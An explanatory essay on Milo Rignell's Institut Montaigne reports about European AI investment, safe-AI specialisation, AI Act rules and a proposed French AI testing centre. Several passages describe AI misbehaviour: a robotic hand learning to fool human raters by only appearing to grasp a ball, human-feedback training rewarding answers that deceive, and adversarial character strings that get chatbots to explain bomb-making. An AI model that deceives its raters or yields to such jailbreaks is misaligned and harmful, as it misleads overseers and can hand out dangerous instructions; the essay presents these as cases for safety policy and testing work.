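# Milo Rignell's Institut Montaigne reports on French and European AI strategy

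## Rignell's reports and where they place France and Europe in AI

Milo Rignell is a policy analyst who wrote two papers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for Institut Montaigne, a think tank in Paris. *Investing in safe and trustworthy AI* came out in April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT. In it, he argues that Europe, which trails the United States and China in AI generally, should specialise in AI that people can rely on. *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* ("For a French AI authority") followed in January 2024, just after the UK, the US and Singapore had announced AI safety institutes. In this second paper, he asks the French state to create a public body that tests the most capable models.

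### The author and the institute

Rignell studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and co-founded an online education startup in 2015. He joined Institut Montaigne in 2018 as chief of staff to its director, then ran its innovation programme. There he launched Destination AI, an online AI literacy course with more than 300,000 learners, according to Institut Montaigne's *Milo Rignell* page. From 2022 he led the institute's work on digital policy. By March 2025 he had moved to LightOn, a French AI company, as head of operations.

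The institute calls itself independent, and its members are mostly companies. The list at the back of the 2023 paper includes Google, Microsoft France, Amazon, IBM France and Airbus. Some of these had a direct stake in what Rignell was writing about: Google and Microsoft sell the kind of AI he wanted the EU to regulate, and Airbus builds the kind of machine in which a software failure kills people. That did not stop him from naming Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing among the chatbots whose makers could not prevent false, violent or biased output. (Airbus no longer appears on the institute's list of March 2025. The three American technology companies with the largest cloud businesses still do.)

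Rignell is the only named author of the two AI papers. The institute's profile also credits him with heading the work on four of its other digital reports, but the acknowledgements in two of them describe a smaller role. For *Mobiliser et former les talents du numérique* (May 2023), on tech talent, he was one of eleven working-group members under three outside chairs, one of them the president of IBM France. For *Infrastructures numériques* (March 2025), Rignell, by then LightOn's head of operations, sat on the working group and reviewed the text, while five other people served as rapporteurs. Both reports are collective documents, so their claims represent the institute more than Rignell. The other two, *Cybersécurité* and *Blockchain* (both June 2023), lie mostly outside AI.

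He also wrote short articles for the institute's website, including a run on European investment and finance in 2021 and 2022 and a smaller number on AI. In March 2021 he and Tanya Perelmuter made the case for public understanding of AI. In April, two years before the first AI paper, he and Georgina Wright called on the EU to do more to foster trust in the technology. That August he wrote alone about a European path to AI. An article from July 2023 discusses the balance between technical progress and global governance.

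### General-purpose AI and its three safety problems

Until recently, an AI system did one job, such as playing chess, translating text or finding objects in pictures. Rignell's papers are about general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, including some it was never specifically trained for. ChatGPT is the familiar example. The 2023 paper also cites Gato, a Google DeepMind system that could do more than 600 tasks, including chatting, playing video games and moving a robot arm.

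These systems are built with machine learning. Programmers of older "expert systems" write the rules themselves, such as "if the patient has symptom X, suspect disease Y", whereas a machine-learning system works out statistical regularities from examples. Large language models, the type behind ChatGPT, learn to predict the next item in a sequence from enormous quantities of text. Rignell points out in the 2024 paper that the items can also be sounds, images or the movements of a robot. This helps explain why one technique yields so many abilities.

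The terms "model", "system" and "frontier AI" also matter for the rules he proposes. In 2023 he used "model" and "system" as synonyms, but by 2024 he distinguished them. GPT-4 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds an interface, internet access and other tools to the model. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, so the models it covers change with each generation.

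For what can go wrong, Rignell borrows a scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American think tank, which sorts AI safety problems into three families:

- Robustness: the system works reliably even in situations it has not met before.
- Explainability and transparency: a human operator can understand and analyse the system's behaviour, and so check that it works as it should.
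- Specification of objectives: the goal that the system pursues is the one its designers meant. Researchers also call this the alignment problem.

His main example is a cancer classifier. Its developers trained it on images of tumours labelled benign or malignant. The malignant ones more often included a ruler, which someone had placed there to measure the tumour. The system had no concept of a tumour. It learned whichever features distinguished the two sets of images, and the ruler distinguished them well. Outside the training set, the ruler is no longer a reliable sign of malignancy, so the system can classify a malignant tumour photographed without one as benign.

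Rignell uses the case to illustrate the first two problems. The classifier was not robust, since it depended on a correlation that vanished in new surroundings, and nobody could see inside it to notice the mistake early. The case could also illustrate the third problem, because the developers wanted a system that recognises cancer but had asked for one that reproduces the labels on a particular set of images. A single failure can therefore belong to all three families.

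Robustness also includes resistance to deliberate attacks. Someone who knows how an image classifier works can alter a stop sign with a few strokes of black marker that a driver would not notice, and a self-driving car may then fail to recognise the sign.

The purest examples of bad specification in the 2023 paper come from robotics. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for getting the flat face of the red block as high as possible. The robot turned the red block upside down instead. In another 2017 experiment, people watched a robotic hand and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the viewer so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The second case matters more for general-purpose AI because OpenAI used the same training method, reinforcement learning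 from human feedback, for ChatGPT. People choose between answers, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer, which can include answers that fool them.

Rignell calls the goal "safe and trustworthy AI", which covers systems that do not endanger people's safety or fundamental rights and, more broadly, systems that act for the good of the user and society. He pairs this with seven requirements that a European Commission expert group drew up in 2019, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and environmental well-being. A system could do well on privacy but badly on robustness, and Rignell looks to technical standards to determine how much each requirement should count.

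### How far behind Europe was

The clearest evidence is private investment. The 2023 paper takes its figures from the AI Index, an annual statistical report by Stanford University. In 2021, private investors put $52.87 billion into AI in the United States, $17.21 billion in China and $6.42 billion in the European Union. The US figure was about eight times the EU's, and China's was nearly three times the EU's. Worldwide, private investment in AI reached $92 billion in 2022, almost twenty times its 2013 level.

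The gap looks smaller on a broader measure. Also in 2021, the Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank, compared the three regions on 30 indicators of talent, research, development, hardware, adoption and data. The United States scored 44.6, China 32 and Europe 23.3. These scores total 99.9, so they appear to be shares of 100 points. If so, Europe had nearly a quarter of the combined strength of the three regions, but its companies drew only about 8% of the three regions' combined private investment.

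Capital had meanwhile become decisive in AI. The *State of AI Report* for 2022 found that the computing power behind the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold over roughly a decade. Universities' share of those experiments fell from 60% to almost nothing. This particularly hurts Europe, because much of its strength in AI is in public laboratories. Rignell concludes that political will and large public budgets would not close the gap by themselves, since private companies make most of the major advances and hire most of the best people. These figures predate the investment boom that ChatGPT set off, so if anything they understate how hard it was for Europe to compete by April 2023.

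### What France had

Rignell weighs this against a list of French assets, starting with people. MacroPolo, an American research group, tracked where the top 0.5% of AI researchers had studied and where they worked. In its 2019 data, 8% of them worked in France, more than in the UK (6%) but fewer than in Canada (10%). France had trained 6% of them as undergraduates, so it was a modest net importer of talent. The United States had trained 35% and employed 65%.

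The 8% counts people who work in France, regardless of who employs them. The 2023 paper mentions Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies with research labs in the country, so some of these people worked for American companies. France was also short of workers in digital jobs below this level. The tech talent working group calculated that about 85,000 of the 945,000 jobs in the core digital trades were vacant in 2022.

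Bloom, a large language model, is the asset that comes closest to the systems Rignell cares about. The startup Hugging Face released it in July 2022 after a collaboration of more than 1,000 scientists. Teams from two French public research bodies, CNRS and Inria, played a large part, and the model was trained on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Bloom showed that a public project could still build a model of this size, at a time when universities had all but disappeared from the largest experiments. It proved that France had the skills and the machine, but it did not put France level with the leaders of 2023. Rignell describes it as able to compete with OpenAI's models, "GPT-3 at the time", but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a month before his paper. The 2024 paper reports that the model behind ChatGPT at its launch beat 25% of human test-takers on the quantitative part of the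 GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, while GPT-4 beat 80%.

The other technical assets grew out of heavy industry. France runs a series of state research programmes called Great Challenges (*Grands Défis*), each aimed at one technological obstacle and modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency. One of them, with nearly €100 million of public money, set out to make AI reliable enough to certify. The largest share, €45 million, went to Confiance.ai, a group of about 40 industrial companies, startups and research centres. The group builds shared tools for every stage of AI development, from data collection to final evaluation, above all for critical systems such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. The programme also helped pay for an AI testing platform at LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, which has since gained real experience in evaluating AI.

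American software companies have had little reason to acquire this expertise, but it was developed for a different kind of AI. An engineer who certifies an aircraft component knows what it is for and can list the conditions it will face, which nobody can do for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. The 2023 paper leaves open how much of the French expertise carries over, and the whole case for specialising depends on this.

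The European Commission had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the general requirements of its draft AI Act into detailed technical standards by mid-2025. Under the draft, a company can show that its product complies with the law by following those standards, so whoever writes them has considerable influence over what "trustworthy" means in practice. France chaired several of the working groups, including the one on a unified approach to the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

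Figures in an appendix to the 2023 paper show Europe well behind North America in trustworthy AI, the field that was supposed to be Europe's speciality. North America produced 75% of the 2021 publications at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI, while Europe and Central Asia together produced 17%. The EU gave its two main research networks on trustworthy AI €12 million each over four years, while Anthropic, an American company founded in 2021 to work on AI safety, raised more than $700 million in less than a year. The appendix also lists €2.6 trillion by 2030 for a European partnership on AI, data and robotics. That must be a slip for billion, since the EU's entire seven-year budget is a little over one trillion.

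### Where Europe stood by 2025

The institute returned to Europe's position in March 2025, when its infrastructure working group reported that European companies owned almost ten times fewer graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, than American companies did. The outlook for public supercomputers was better. Jupiter and Alice Recoque, two new machines each capable of a billion billion operations per second, were due to raise Europe's share of world supercomputing power to 19% in 2026. The group warned that without further investment, that share could drop to 5% by 2030.

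The tenfold shortfall is the better of the two numbers for judging Europe's place in advanced AI, because companies now train nearly all the leading models on their own or a cloud provider's hardware rather than on public supercomputers. It is also close to the eightfold gap in private investment in 2021. Chips and investment are different measures, so comparing the two gaps cannot prove that Europe fell further behind in those four years, but it shows no sign that Europe caught up.

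Pledges made around the AI Action Summit of February 2025 came to €109 billion for France and €200 billion for the EU, mostly to build digital infrastructure. These sums are far larger than the $6.42 billion of 2021, but that figure is money investors actually put in within a single year. The working group welcomed the commitment but doubted that it would be enough, since data centres are only one part of the supply chain, and the chips and cloud services still come largely from abroad.

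## The case for specialising in safe AI, with its plans for money, talent and computing power

Europe could not outspend the United States or China on AI, so Rignell looked for a part of the field where money would count for less. In Institut Montaigne's 2023 paper, he settled on safety. His argument has five steps:

1. Spending alone will not close Europe's general gap, because private companies make most of the advances.
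2. Unreliability keeps AI out of critical machines and holds back general-purpose AI.
3. Models do not become reliable simply by getting larger.
4. EU law will create demand for safe products.
5. France already has much of the expertise.

Rignell concludes from these five steps that safety is Europe's best way to stand out. The investment figures for 2021 support the first step well, but the evidence for the other four is weaker.

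### Who would pay for reliability

Machine learning could spread at Spotify despite its errors because a bad song recommendation does little harm, but an aircraft maker has to know how a component will behave in every situation it may meet. Rignell reports that only 10 to 15% of industrial companies had managed to move AI into regular production, and he sees a huge market for AI that meets industry's safety standards. The figure doesn't show the causes, which could include poor data, high costs or a shortage of engineers.

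General-purpose AI has a similar problem, in that chatbots invent facts and struggle with requests that leave something important unsaid. Rignell gives the example of a user who asks for plans of a house in the style of the architect Frank Gehry without saying that it must also stand up. Such failures limit what people can do with these systems, but they have not kept customers away from AI. In a McKinsey survey cited in the 2023 paper, 56% of respondents reported in 2021 that their organisation used AI in at least one function, up from 50% a year earlier.

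AI must be reliable to be used in aircraft and nuclear plants, but reliability is only one of several selling points for a chatbot. This favours a European specialist in industrial AI more than one in general-purpose AI, where Rignell wanted the new money to go.

### Whether larger models are more reliable

Scaling laws describe how a language model's performance improves fairly predictably as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), data and computing power. Rignell argues that safety does not follow these laws, and that reliability needs "real conceptual advances". If safety did follow them, the richest companies would also build the safest models, and Europe would gain little by specialising.

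His evidence is a chart from TruthfulQA, a test that Lin and colleagues published in 2021. The test asks questions that many people get wrong because of a misconception and measures how often a model repeats the mistake. The models in the chart range from 60 million to 175 billion parameters, and the larger ones are no more truthful than the smaller ones.

A simple explanation is that a model trained only to predict text picks up the errors people write, and a larger model can reproduce them more faithfully. But the chart covers only one kind of falsehood, in models older than ChatGPT. It doesn't show whether larger models make fewer mistakes of other kinds, or whether size helps once developers add further training. Rignell credits reinforcement learning from human feedback with much of the recent improvement in ChatGPT and GPT-4.

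By March 2025, developers were relying less on size alone. According to Institut Montaigne's infrastructure working group, the makers of the most advanced models were using more computing power for later training than for the initial training run, and further gains depended increasingly on the computing power a model uses while producing an answer. The group also pointed to small IBM models with 2 billion parameters, which the company designed to minimise invented answers. That aim does not prove the models succeed, and the group was writing more about performance in general than about truthfulness, but these developments fit Rignell's view that size is not enough.

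It gives less support to his conclusion. The new methods he describes came largely from the companies that Europe was supposed to get ahead of. OpenAI used human feedback for ChatGPT, and Anthropic developed "constitutional" AI, in which a dozen or so written principles shape a chatbot's behaviour. A smaller player has a chance if reliability depends on ideas as well as size, but the large laboratories can also come up with new ideas, and they have the computing power to test them.

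### What law and engineering could contribute

The draft AI Act would apply to foreign companies as well as European ones, with fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. Rignell expected its influence to spread in two ways, as that of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had. Companies might apply the European rules everywhere to avoid making separate products for different markets, and other governments might copy the law. He also expected companies to apply technical standards to products outside the law's strictest categories, to reassure customers with a recognised label.

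All this would raise demand for safe AI, but American companies could meet that demand too. Rignell accepts that safe models start at a disadvantage in an open market because they cost more and take longer to build. A law that imposes the same costs on everyone removes much of that disadvantage, but it gives customers no particular reason to buy from a European company. The GDPR is a good precedent for spreading European rules abroad, but not for building up European industry.

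Institut Montaigne was also less enthusiastic about regulation two years later. A chapter of its infrastructure report describes excessive EU obligations as self-sabotage, and the report's English summary, *Digital Infrastructures* (2025), calls for changes to French and European rules to create "a more business-friendly environment". These passages are about digital infrastructure in general, not the AI Act, but they are hard to reconcile with a strategy that needs regulation to create its market.

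Among areas of French expertise, Rignell particularly emphasises formal methods, which engineers use to prove mathematically that a program satisfies a specification. They work well when someone can write the specification. Nobody can write one for a general-purpose chatbot, which is what Rignell means by the problem of specifying objectives, so formal methods cannot prove that the model does what its users want. They could still help with narrower properties, or with the ordinary software around the model.

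Other countries were already working on trustworthy AI. Rignell acknowledges in an appendix that the United States led research in the field, including on how to specify objectives. In China, a government-backed industry alliance had issued its first certificates of trustworthy AI, for facial recognition systems, in November 2021.

### Six recommendations and their price

The first six of the paper's ten recommendations concern research and training. The other four concern regulation.

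| Recommendation | Instrument | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attract foreign researchers | A call from the highest level of government | No separate budget |
| 2. Build safe general-purpose AI | A Great Challenge, run as a public interest grouping | €100 million to start |
| 3. Study human preferences | A research hub at an existing institute | €50–100 million |
| 4. Work with other EU countries | An EU flagship, looser state aid rules, or both | About €1 billion for a flagship |
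| 5. Measure progress | Two benchmarks | €1 million |
| 6. Train safety specialists | A condition on public training funds | No new money |

The national research items (recommendations 2, 3 and 5) add up to €151–201 million, a large sum by French standards. The existing national research programme on AI, under three public research bodies, had €73 million over five years. The state's innovation fund could spend up to €120 million a year on all its Great Challenges, so the new Challenge would use most of one year's money.

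Rignell modelled the call to researchers on "Make Our Planet Great Again", Emmanuel Macron's appeal to climate scientists in June 2017, after the United States decided to leave the Paris climate agreement. He believed that a growing number of researchers thought the leading AI companies put raw performance ahead of safety, and that France could attract these researchers by promising to put safety first. The call depends on the project and the research hub that follow it, because the researchers would need somewhere to work. Several students of EffiSciences, a student association that runs courses on AI safety, had already taken jobs abroad for lack of openings in France.

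The hub would study how to turn human preferences into goals for a machine. Different methods can produce different behaviour. With human feedback, the system learns from the choices of particular people, who in ChatGPT's case included workers in Kenya. With written principles, the company that writes them decides the system's goals. With inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers a person's goals from what they do, and researchers have used this method to teach a system to fly a helicopter. Rignell compares choosing a method to choosing an electoral system, since Germany and the United Kingdom are both democracies but turn votes into governments in very different ways. He wanted economists, philosophers and psychologists to work on the question with AI researchers.

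This is the strongest of the spending proposals. The American National Science Foundation had just announced a $20 million programme on AI safety, so €50–100 million could have made France a major public funder of a small field. The hub would also have needed help from its rivals, and Rignell suggests partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a centre at Berkeley, partly to make up for French weakness in reinforcement learning.

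The benchmarks look underfunded. One would measure general ability, and regulators could use it to decide whether a system counts as general-purpose. The other would measure trustworthiness and give researchers a target. BIG-Bench, the paper's main example of a general benchmark, has more than 200 tasks, and Google built it with OpenAI and 132 other institutions. Rignell also notes that models soon reach top scores on most benchmarks, so a public body would have to keep replacing its tests, and €1 million would not pay for that for long.

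Rignell's Recommendation 6 would make a module on safety a condition of training funding under the second phase of France's national AI strategy. A research institute would prepare the teaching material. The measure would cost little and could reach many people, since the second phase reserved more than €750 million, half of its budget, for training.

### The European flagship and a misplaced trillion

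EU flagships are research programmes that last about ten years and receive around €1 billion each. Earlier ones covered graphene, batteries, the human brain and quantum technology. A flagship on safe AI would have had about €100 million a year for the whole of Europe. The alternative was to make safe AI an "important project of common European interest". This status relaxes the EU's limits on state aid so that governments can subsidise a cross-border project more heavily, but it provides no funding itself.

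Rignell suggests that the flagship could draw on the resources of the EU partnership on AI, data and robotics, for which the English edition of his paper gives an impossible budget of €2.6 trillion. The error is already in the French edition, Institut Montaigne's *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (2023), which has 2,600 billion, including 1,300 billion from the European Commission. With €2.6 billion rather than €2.6 trillion, the partnership would have to give up more than a third of its funds to pay for a €1 billion flagship.

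### A rival to OpenAI for €100 million

The Great Challenge had the most ambitious goal: to produce one or two companies with state-of-the-art safe models that could compete with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. As a public interest grouping, a legal form in which public and private partners pool resources, it could quickly bring in staff from universities and companies. Rignell wanted its managers chosen without regard to nationality and protected from political interference. He took the British research agency ARIA as a model.

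The budget is too small for the goal. The Great Challenge would have started with less than a sixth of the $700 million that the 2023 paper reports for Anthropic's first fundraising, and that money might have been split between two companies. Even at its upper end, the whole national research package comes to less than a third of Anthropic's sum. The infrastructure working group later gave estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. By those estimates, the French project could have afforded about one training run on the scale of GPT-4, with little left for salaries or failed experiments.

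Training costs were also rising, by about 2.4-fold a year according to an estimate by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a French think tank. At that rate, a €100 million training run would cost €576 million two years later. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had found large efficiency gains through better model design and training methods, so a newcomer need not spend as much as the leaders. But the think tank did not expect the leading companies to spend less as a result.

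Rignell meant the €100 million only to get the project started. The project could then raise European, philanthropic or private money and make deals with AI companies or suppliers of computing power. That makes the plan more realistic, but its success would also depend on the private investment that Europe already lacked.

This goal also conflicts with the call to researchers, which was to promise that France would support safety "without seeking to advance raw performance beyond the state of the art". A company can in principle match the state of the art without going beyond it, but this is difficult in practice because the frontier moves. A company that only wants to keep up still has to build much more capable models every year, and its investors are unlikely to object if it gets ahead. Anthropic is an example of the danger. Its founders set it up to work on safety, yet Rignell lists it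 among the companies whose priorities disappoint safety researchers. He proposes a public-interest mission and independent managers for the Great Challenge, but he does not explain what would make the companies that came out of it keep the promise.

### How much computing power safe AI needs

Rignell expected scarce data and computing power to be "less of a handicap" in trustworthy AI than in AI generally. This is plausible for some of the work, because a mathematician who proves a property of a small program, or a philosopher who studies how people express preferences, needs little computing power.

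It is much less plausible for general-purpose AI. The same paper charts a 300,000-fold rise in the computing needs of the largest experiments, or about 3.5-fold a year for ten years. It also describes abilities, such as arithmetic, that appeared suddenly once models passed a certain size. A laboratory that can only afford small models cannot study how those abilities fail, because its models do not have them. It would need access to someone else's large model, on the owner's terms.

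The infrastructure working group gave computing power far more importance. It forecast that in 2026 American private companies would have about 450,000 graphics processors and European ones 50,000. It put Europe's share of the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers at 12% in 2024. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques counted only computing power used for AI and put Europe's share at 4%, which is the more relevant figure here.

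The group's main proposal was for France to start building at least six more supercomputers of the same class as Jupiter and Alice Recoque, each with a speed of one exaflop. Together with existing plans, these would give Europe 9 exaflops, about 15% of the world total of 59 projected for 2030. The group put Europe's needs at 15 exaflops, so six new machines would still leave it with only 60% of what it needs. The projection assumes that the world total keeps growing by 39% a year, but the computing power used to train foundation models has been growing nearly fourfold a year.

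Public supercomputers would not meet the needs of a company that wants to rival OpenAI. GENCI, the agency that runs France's public supercomputers, offers free time on them but requires users to publish their results. The working group estimated that Europe needed €2.5–3 billion of investment in private computing, at least 25 times the budget of the 2023 Great Challenge.

Institut Montaigne's infrastructure report advises the EU against racing the United States to build foundation models. It recommends a few specialised models that can handle several kinds of data, ideally open source, with long-term support. Like Rignell in 2023, it argues that Europe should concentrate on areas where it has an advantage, but it no longer chooses safety as that area and drops the plan for a rival to OpenAI. Rignell was a member of the group, though the report does not record whether he pressed for the change.

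### Training enough people

The tech talent working group covered a much larger workforce than the few specialists Rignell wanted to attract. It counted AI and data jobs among the core digital trades, which it expected to grow by almost 70% between 2022 and 2030, to 1.6 million jobs. Institut Montaigne calculated that France would have to train 845,000 people between 2023 and 2030 to fill them. The number trained each year would need to rise from 70,000 to 130,000, with 75,000 coming from schools and universities and 55,000 from retraining.

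The group estimated the need at 478,000 people over the presidential term to 2027. The government's target was 400,000 by 2027, alongside a call for training projects worth €700 million, according to its reply to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. The group wanted to use that call to fund courses that combine digital and other skills.

These forecasts depend heavily on how AI changes the work. The group recognised that AI could automate some skills, above all writing code, but held that this did not change the target. Its central forecast extends the 2017–2022 growth rate of about 6.4% a year, which gives 1.6 million jobs in 2030. At the 3.1% rate of the previous ten years, there would be 1.2 million. Automation could easily make a difference of that size, so the need for 130,000 new people a year is much less certain than the need for people who can check what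 AI systems produce.

Institut Montaigne's tech talent paper makes twelve proposals. The first is a national campaign to attract overlooked candidates, especially women, to digital training and retraining. The next two are a proper digital curriculum for pupils from about the age of twelve and a computer science option in every general secondary school. Every undergraduate course would include 50 to 60 hours of digital training. This training would have been an obvious place for the safety module Rignell had proposed a month earlier, but none of the twelve proposals mentions it.

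## Rules for general-purpose AI and a French authority to test it

The European Commission designed its draft AI Act for products with a known use. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, counts as "high risk", so its maker has to meet strict requirements. The developer of a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 cannot know in advance whether customers will use it for a high-risk purpose or a harmless one. Rignell tries to solve this problem in recommendations 7 to 10 of Institut Montaigne's 2023 paper, and his 2024 proposal for a French AI authority grew out of those recommendations.

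### High-risk duties whatever the use

France had introduced the term "general purpose AI" into the draft law while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. In Recommendation 7, Rignell proposes obligations for such systems. Developers would run "generality tests" across a wide range of tasks to find out whether a model is general-purpose and whether it can do anything on the high-risk list. A public body could order the tests if a developer did not run them. General-purpose systems would have to meet the high-risk requirements as far as possible, whatever their intended use. To limit the burden, a developer could use one general risk-management system and one general assessment for all uses.

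Some duties would continue after release. A developer who learned of a new high-risk use would have to report it. If a customer used the system dangerously, the developer would have to ask for a change, fix the problem, or restrict or withdraw access. Rignell wanted the rules to apply only to the few large models that can do many different things. A speech recognition system would be exempt because it does one job, even if that job is useful in many products.

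The proposal is weak on who would do the checking. Under the draft Act, outside inspectors had to assess some high-risk systems, mainly safety components in goods that already needed an outside inspection, but the makers of most other high-risk systems could assess their own. If OpenAI's model had only been classed as high-risk, OpenAI could therefore have assessed it itself. Rignell does not specify who would carry out the general assessment. He suggests in one passage that CNIL, the data protection authority, might inspect AI systems itself, and in another that it might authorise the inspectors.

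He also wanted to spread these rules abroad. He proposed that the EU and the US recognise each other's technical standards, and that the G20 agree to prohibit AI systems "not aligned with human interests and the common good". An international treaty could follow once experts had defined "aligned", but defining it is the main difficulty. A strict definition would have banned ChatGPT, Bard and Bing for their violent or biased output, while a loose one would have banned very little. Governments also disagree about the common good. China, for instance, requires chatbots' output to fit "socialist values". By 2024 Rignell was suggesting a "Paris Agreement on AI" based on risk assessment, which is a more realistic aim.

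### A mock audit, a sandbox and an incident database

The other three recommendations would prepare France to apply the law. In 2023 auditors had few tools and no standard procedure for AI. They also had to learn to check systems throughout their life, since some machine-learning systems keep changing after release. Rignell therefore proposed a mock audit with volunteer companies (Recommendation 8). Nobody would face penalties or bad publicity, so the auditors could be "(brutally) honest". He expected firms including PwC and Mazars to audit AI. Both are members of Institut Montaigne and stood to gain a new market, though a mock audit would have shown how good their audits were.

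It could also have exposed a conflict between two European laws. An auditor checking whether a system discriminates may need personal data that the GDPR restricts. Rignell asked CNIL to settle the question, and the institute had already proposed in 2020 that auditors be allowed to use such data, but only to measure bias.

Recommendation 9 is to create a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies test whether a product meets the rules before they sell it. Spain had opened one in June 2022, but with few technical resources. Rignell wanted the French version to offer real tests as well as legal advice, and to limit the legal consequences for a company whose system failed. The future AI regulator would run the sandbox with LNE, the national testing laboratory.

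Rignell modelled the incident database (Recommendation 10) on European civil aviation. Everyone who works in aviation must report certain types of incident in a common format, and can also report other types. The first results of an in-depth analysis are due within 30 days. A public database of AI incidents already existed, but companies had little reason to contribute to it. Rignell lists several remedies, including confidentiality for commercial secrets and compulsory reports for some incidents, but doesn't choose between them. Compulsory reporting is probably the most important part of the aviation model, because a company that voluntarily admits a failure may lose customers to one that keeps quiet.

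### Why testing became the priority

Nine months later, Rignell made testing central to his proposals. Institut Montaigne's 2024 paper starts from the fact that the leading models were gaining dangerous abilities and their safeguards did not work.

Security experts worried most about AI that could help design weapons, break into computers and spread, improve itself, or deceive people. Some of this was already visible in April 2023, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built an agent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that could plan and carry out chemistry experiments by itself. It could make ibuprofen, but it was just as able to make illegal drugs or molecules used in chemical weapons.

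Developers train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, found strings of characters that, when added to such a request, could make a chatbot answer it, for example by explaining how to build a bomb. Their method worked on nearly all large language models and could produce a virtually unlimited number of these strings, so blocking the known ones would not help. Rignell was concerned that later and more capable models would have the same weakness.

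People disagreed strongly about how much this mattered, and Rignell sorts them into three camps. The first worries about harm to society, including discrimination, false information, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. The second fears security threats, up to human extinction. The third consists of governments and companies that mainly want to lead in AI, or at least not to depend on whoever does.

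The first two camps disagree partly about when AI more capable than people will arrive. Catastrophic risks are urgent if it could come within two to ten years, but less pressing if it is decades away. The camps also disagree about how much weight to give future generations. Some critics suspected that AI companies were warning of catastrophe to get rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Rignell replies that independent scientists sincerely shared the fear. He calls all three sets of concerns legitimate and points out that the White House was acting on all of them. But the French body he proposes would concentrate on AI systems and how they fail, leaving AI's wider effects on society to other researchers, such as those at an institute on AI and society founded in Paris in December 2023.

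Testing appealed to Rignell because governments could agree on it without agreeing on regulation. The UK and the US had no binding limits on advanced models, and tests could help them see when to step in. The EU was about to have binding rules, and tests could help keep them up to date. Tests by several countries might also ease the race between developers, none of whom wants to spend time on safety while the others press ahead. At the first AI summit, in November 2023, 28 countries including China signed a declaration supporting risk assessment. A separate agreement giving governments access to models before their release had fewer signatories, and China was not among them, so testing was common ground mainly among the US and its allies. Testing also relied on the companies' cooperation, and a government that finds a dangerous model still needs the legal power to stop it.

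### Which models to test

The EU and the US also set different thresholds, though both used the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. By Rignell's account, the AI Act set its threshold for the strictest duties at 10^25 FLOP, about the level of the two or three best models at the time. The US order of October 2023 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, above any existing model. The EU required developers to assess and manage risks, while the US required them to report on how they did so.

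The American threshold was ten times the European one. With training compute growing nearly fourfold a year, the largest models would reach the American threshold about 20 months after the European one.

Using computing power as the measure is a bigger problem than the number chosen for the threshold. Anyone can check computing power against a developer's records, even before training ends, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. The sudden jumps in ability that worried Rignell had begun at 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, which is 100 to 1,000 times below the European threshold. Developers also learn to get more from the same amount of computing, as DeepSeek later did. The generality tests of 2023 would have measured abilities directly. Regulators could use computing power to decide quickly which models to test first, and then use the tests to decide which duties apply.

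### From brake sensors to chatbots

Industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals have managed dangerous products for decades. Rignell summarises their methods in six steps:

1. Decide what level of risk is unacceptable.
2. Identify what could go wrong, including through uses that the developer did not plan.
3. Estimate how likely and how serious each risk is.
4. If a risk is above the limit, change the system or reduce the harm it could do.
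5. Keep checking for as long as the system is in use.
6. Report regularly to show regulators and the people at risk that the level remains acceptable.

He adds that independent outsiders must make the assessment, which fills the gap in his 2023 proposal. AI companies were still writing their own rules. Anthropic's published policy, for example, required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable, but the company chose the levels itself and had not yet defined the higher ones.

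For step 3, many manufacturers use a method that engineers call failure mode, effects and criticality analysis. They score each possible failure on three scales and multiply the scores:

criticality = frequency × severity × detection

In an invented example, a fault in a car's brake sensor is scored from 1 to 10 on how often it occurs, how dangerous it is and how hard it is to notice (the detection score). False readings are fairly rare (3), very dangerous (9) and quite hard to notice (6), so the criticality is 3 × 9 × 6 = 162. If the maker's limit is 100, it has to act. It could add a second sensor and a warning light that comes on when the two disagree. That would make the fault easy to notice, lowering the detection score to 2 and the criticality to 54.

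This works because the sensor has one function and the engineers can measure how often it fails. A general-purpose model has too many uses to measure its failures this way, and Rignell concedes that nobody had a systematic way to assess the risks from its dangerous abilities. The frequency score is especially hard to set. Suppose the risk is that a chatbot gives someone working instructions for a chemical weapon, with scores of 10 for severity and 5 for detection. With a frequency of 1 the result is 50, well within the limit, but with a frequency of 3 it is 150. Test data can't settle which frequency is right, because that depends on how many people try and whether any of them has found a way around the safeguards. The frequency could change overnight if someone posts the method online.

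Because the formula multiplies its factors, a catastrophe can also get a low score if it is rare, and a scale that stops at 10 may give one death and a million deaths the same score. For the worst outcomes, a regulator would do better to set a fixed limit on a model's capabilities. The formula is more useful for ordinary failures in a known setting, such as errors by a bank's customer service chatbot.

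### The AI Evaluation Centre

France had signed the agreement on early access to models but had no public body with the staff to test them. LNE evaluated AI, and CNIL was helping three AI projects in a sandbox for personal data, but neither tested large general-purpose models. Rignell wanted the government to create an AI Evaluation Centre in the first half of 2024, before the next AI summit in France.

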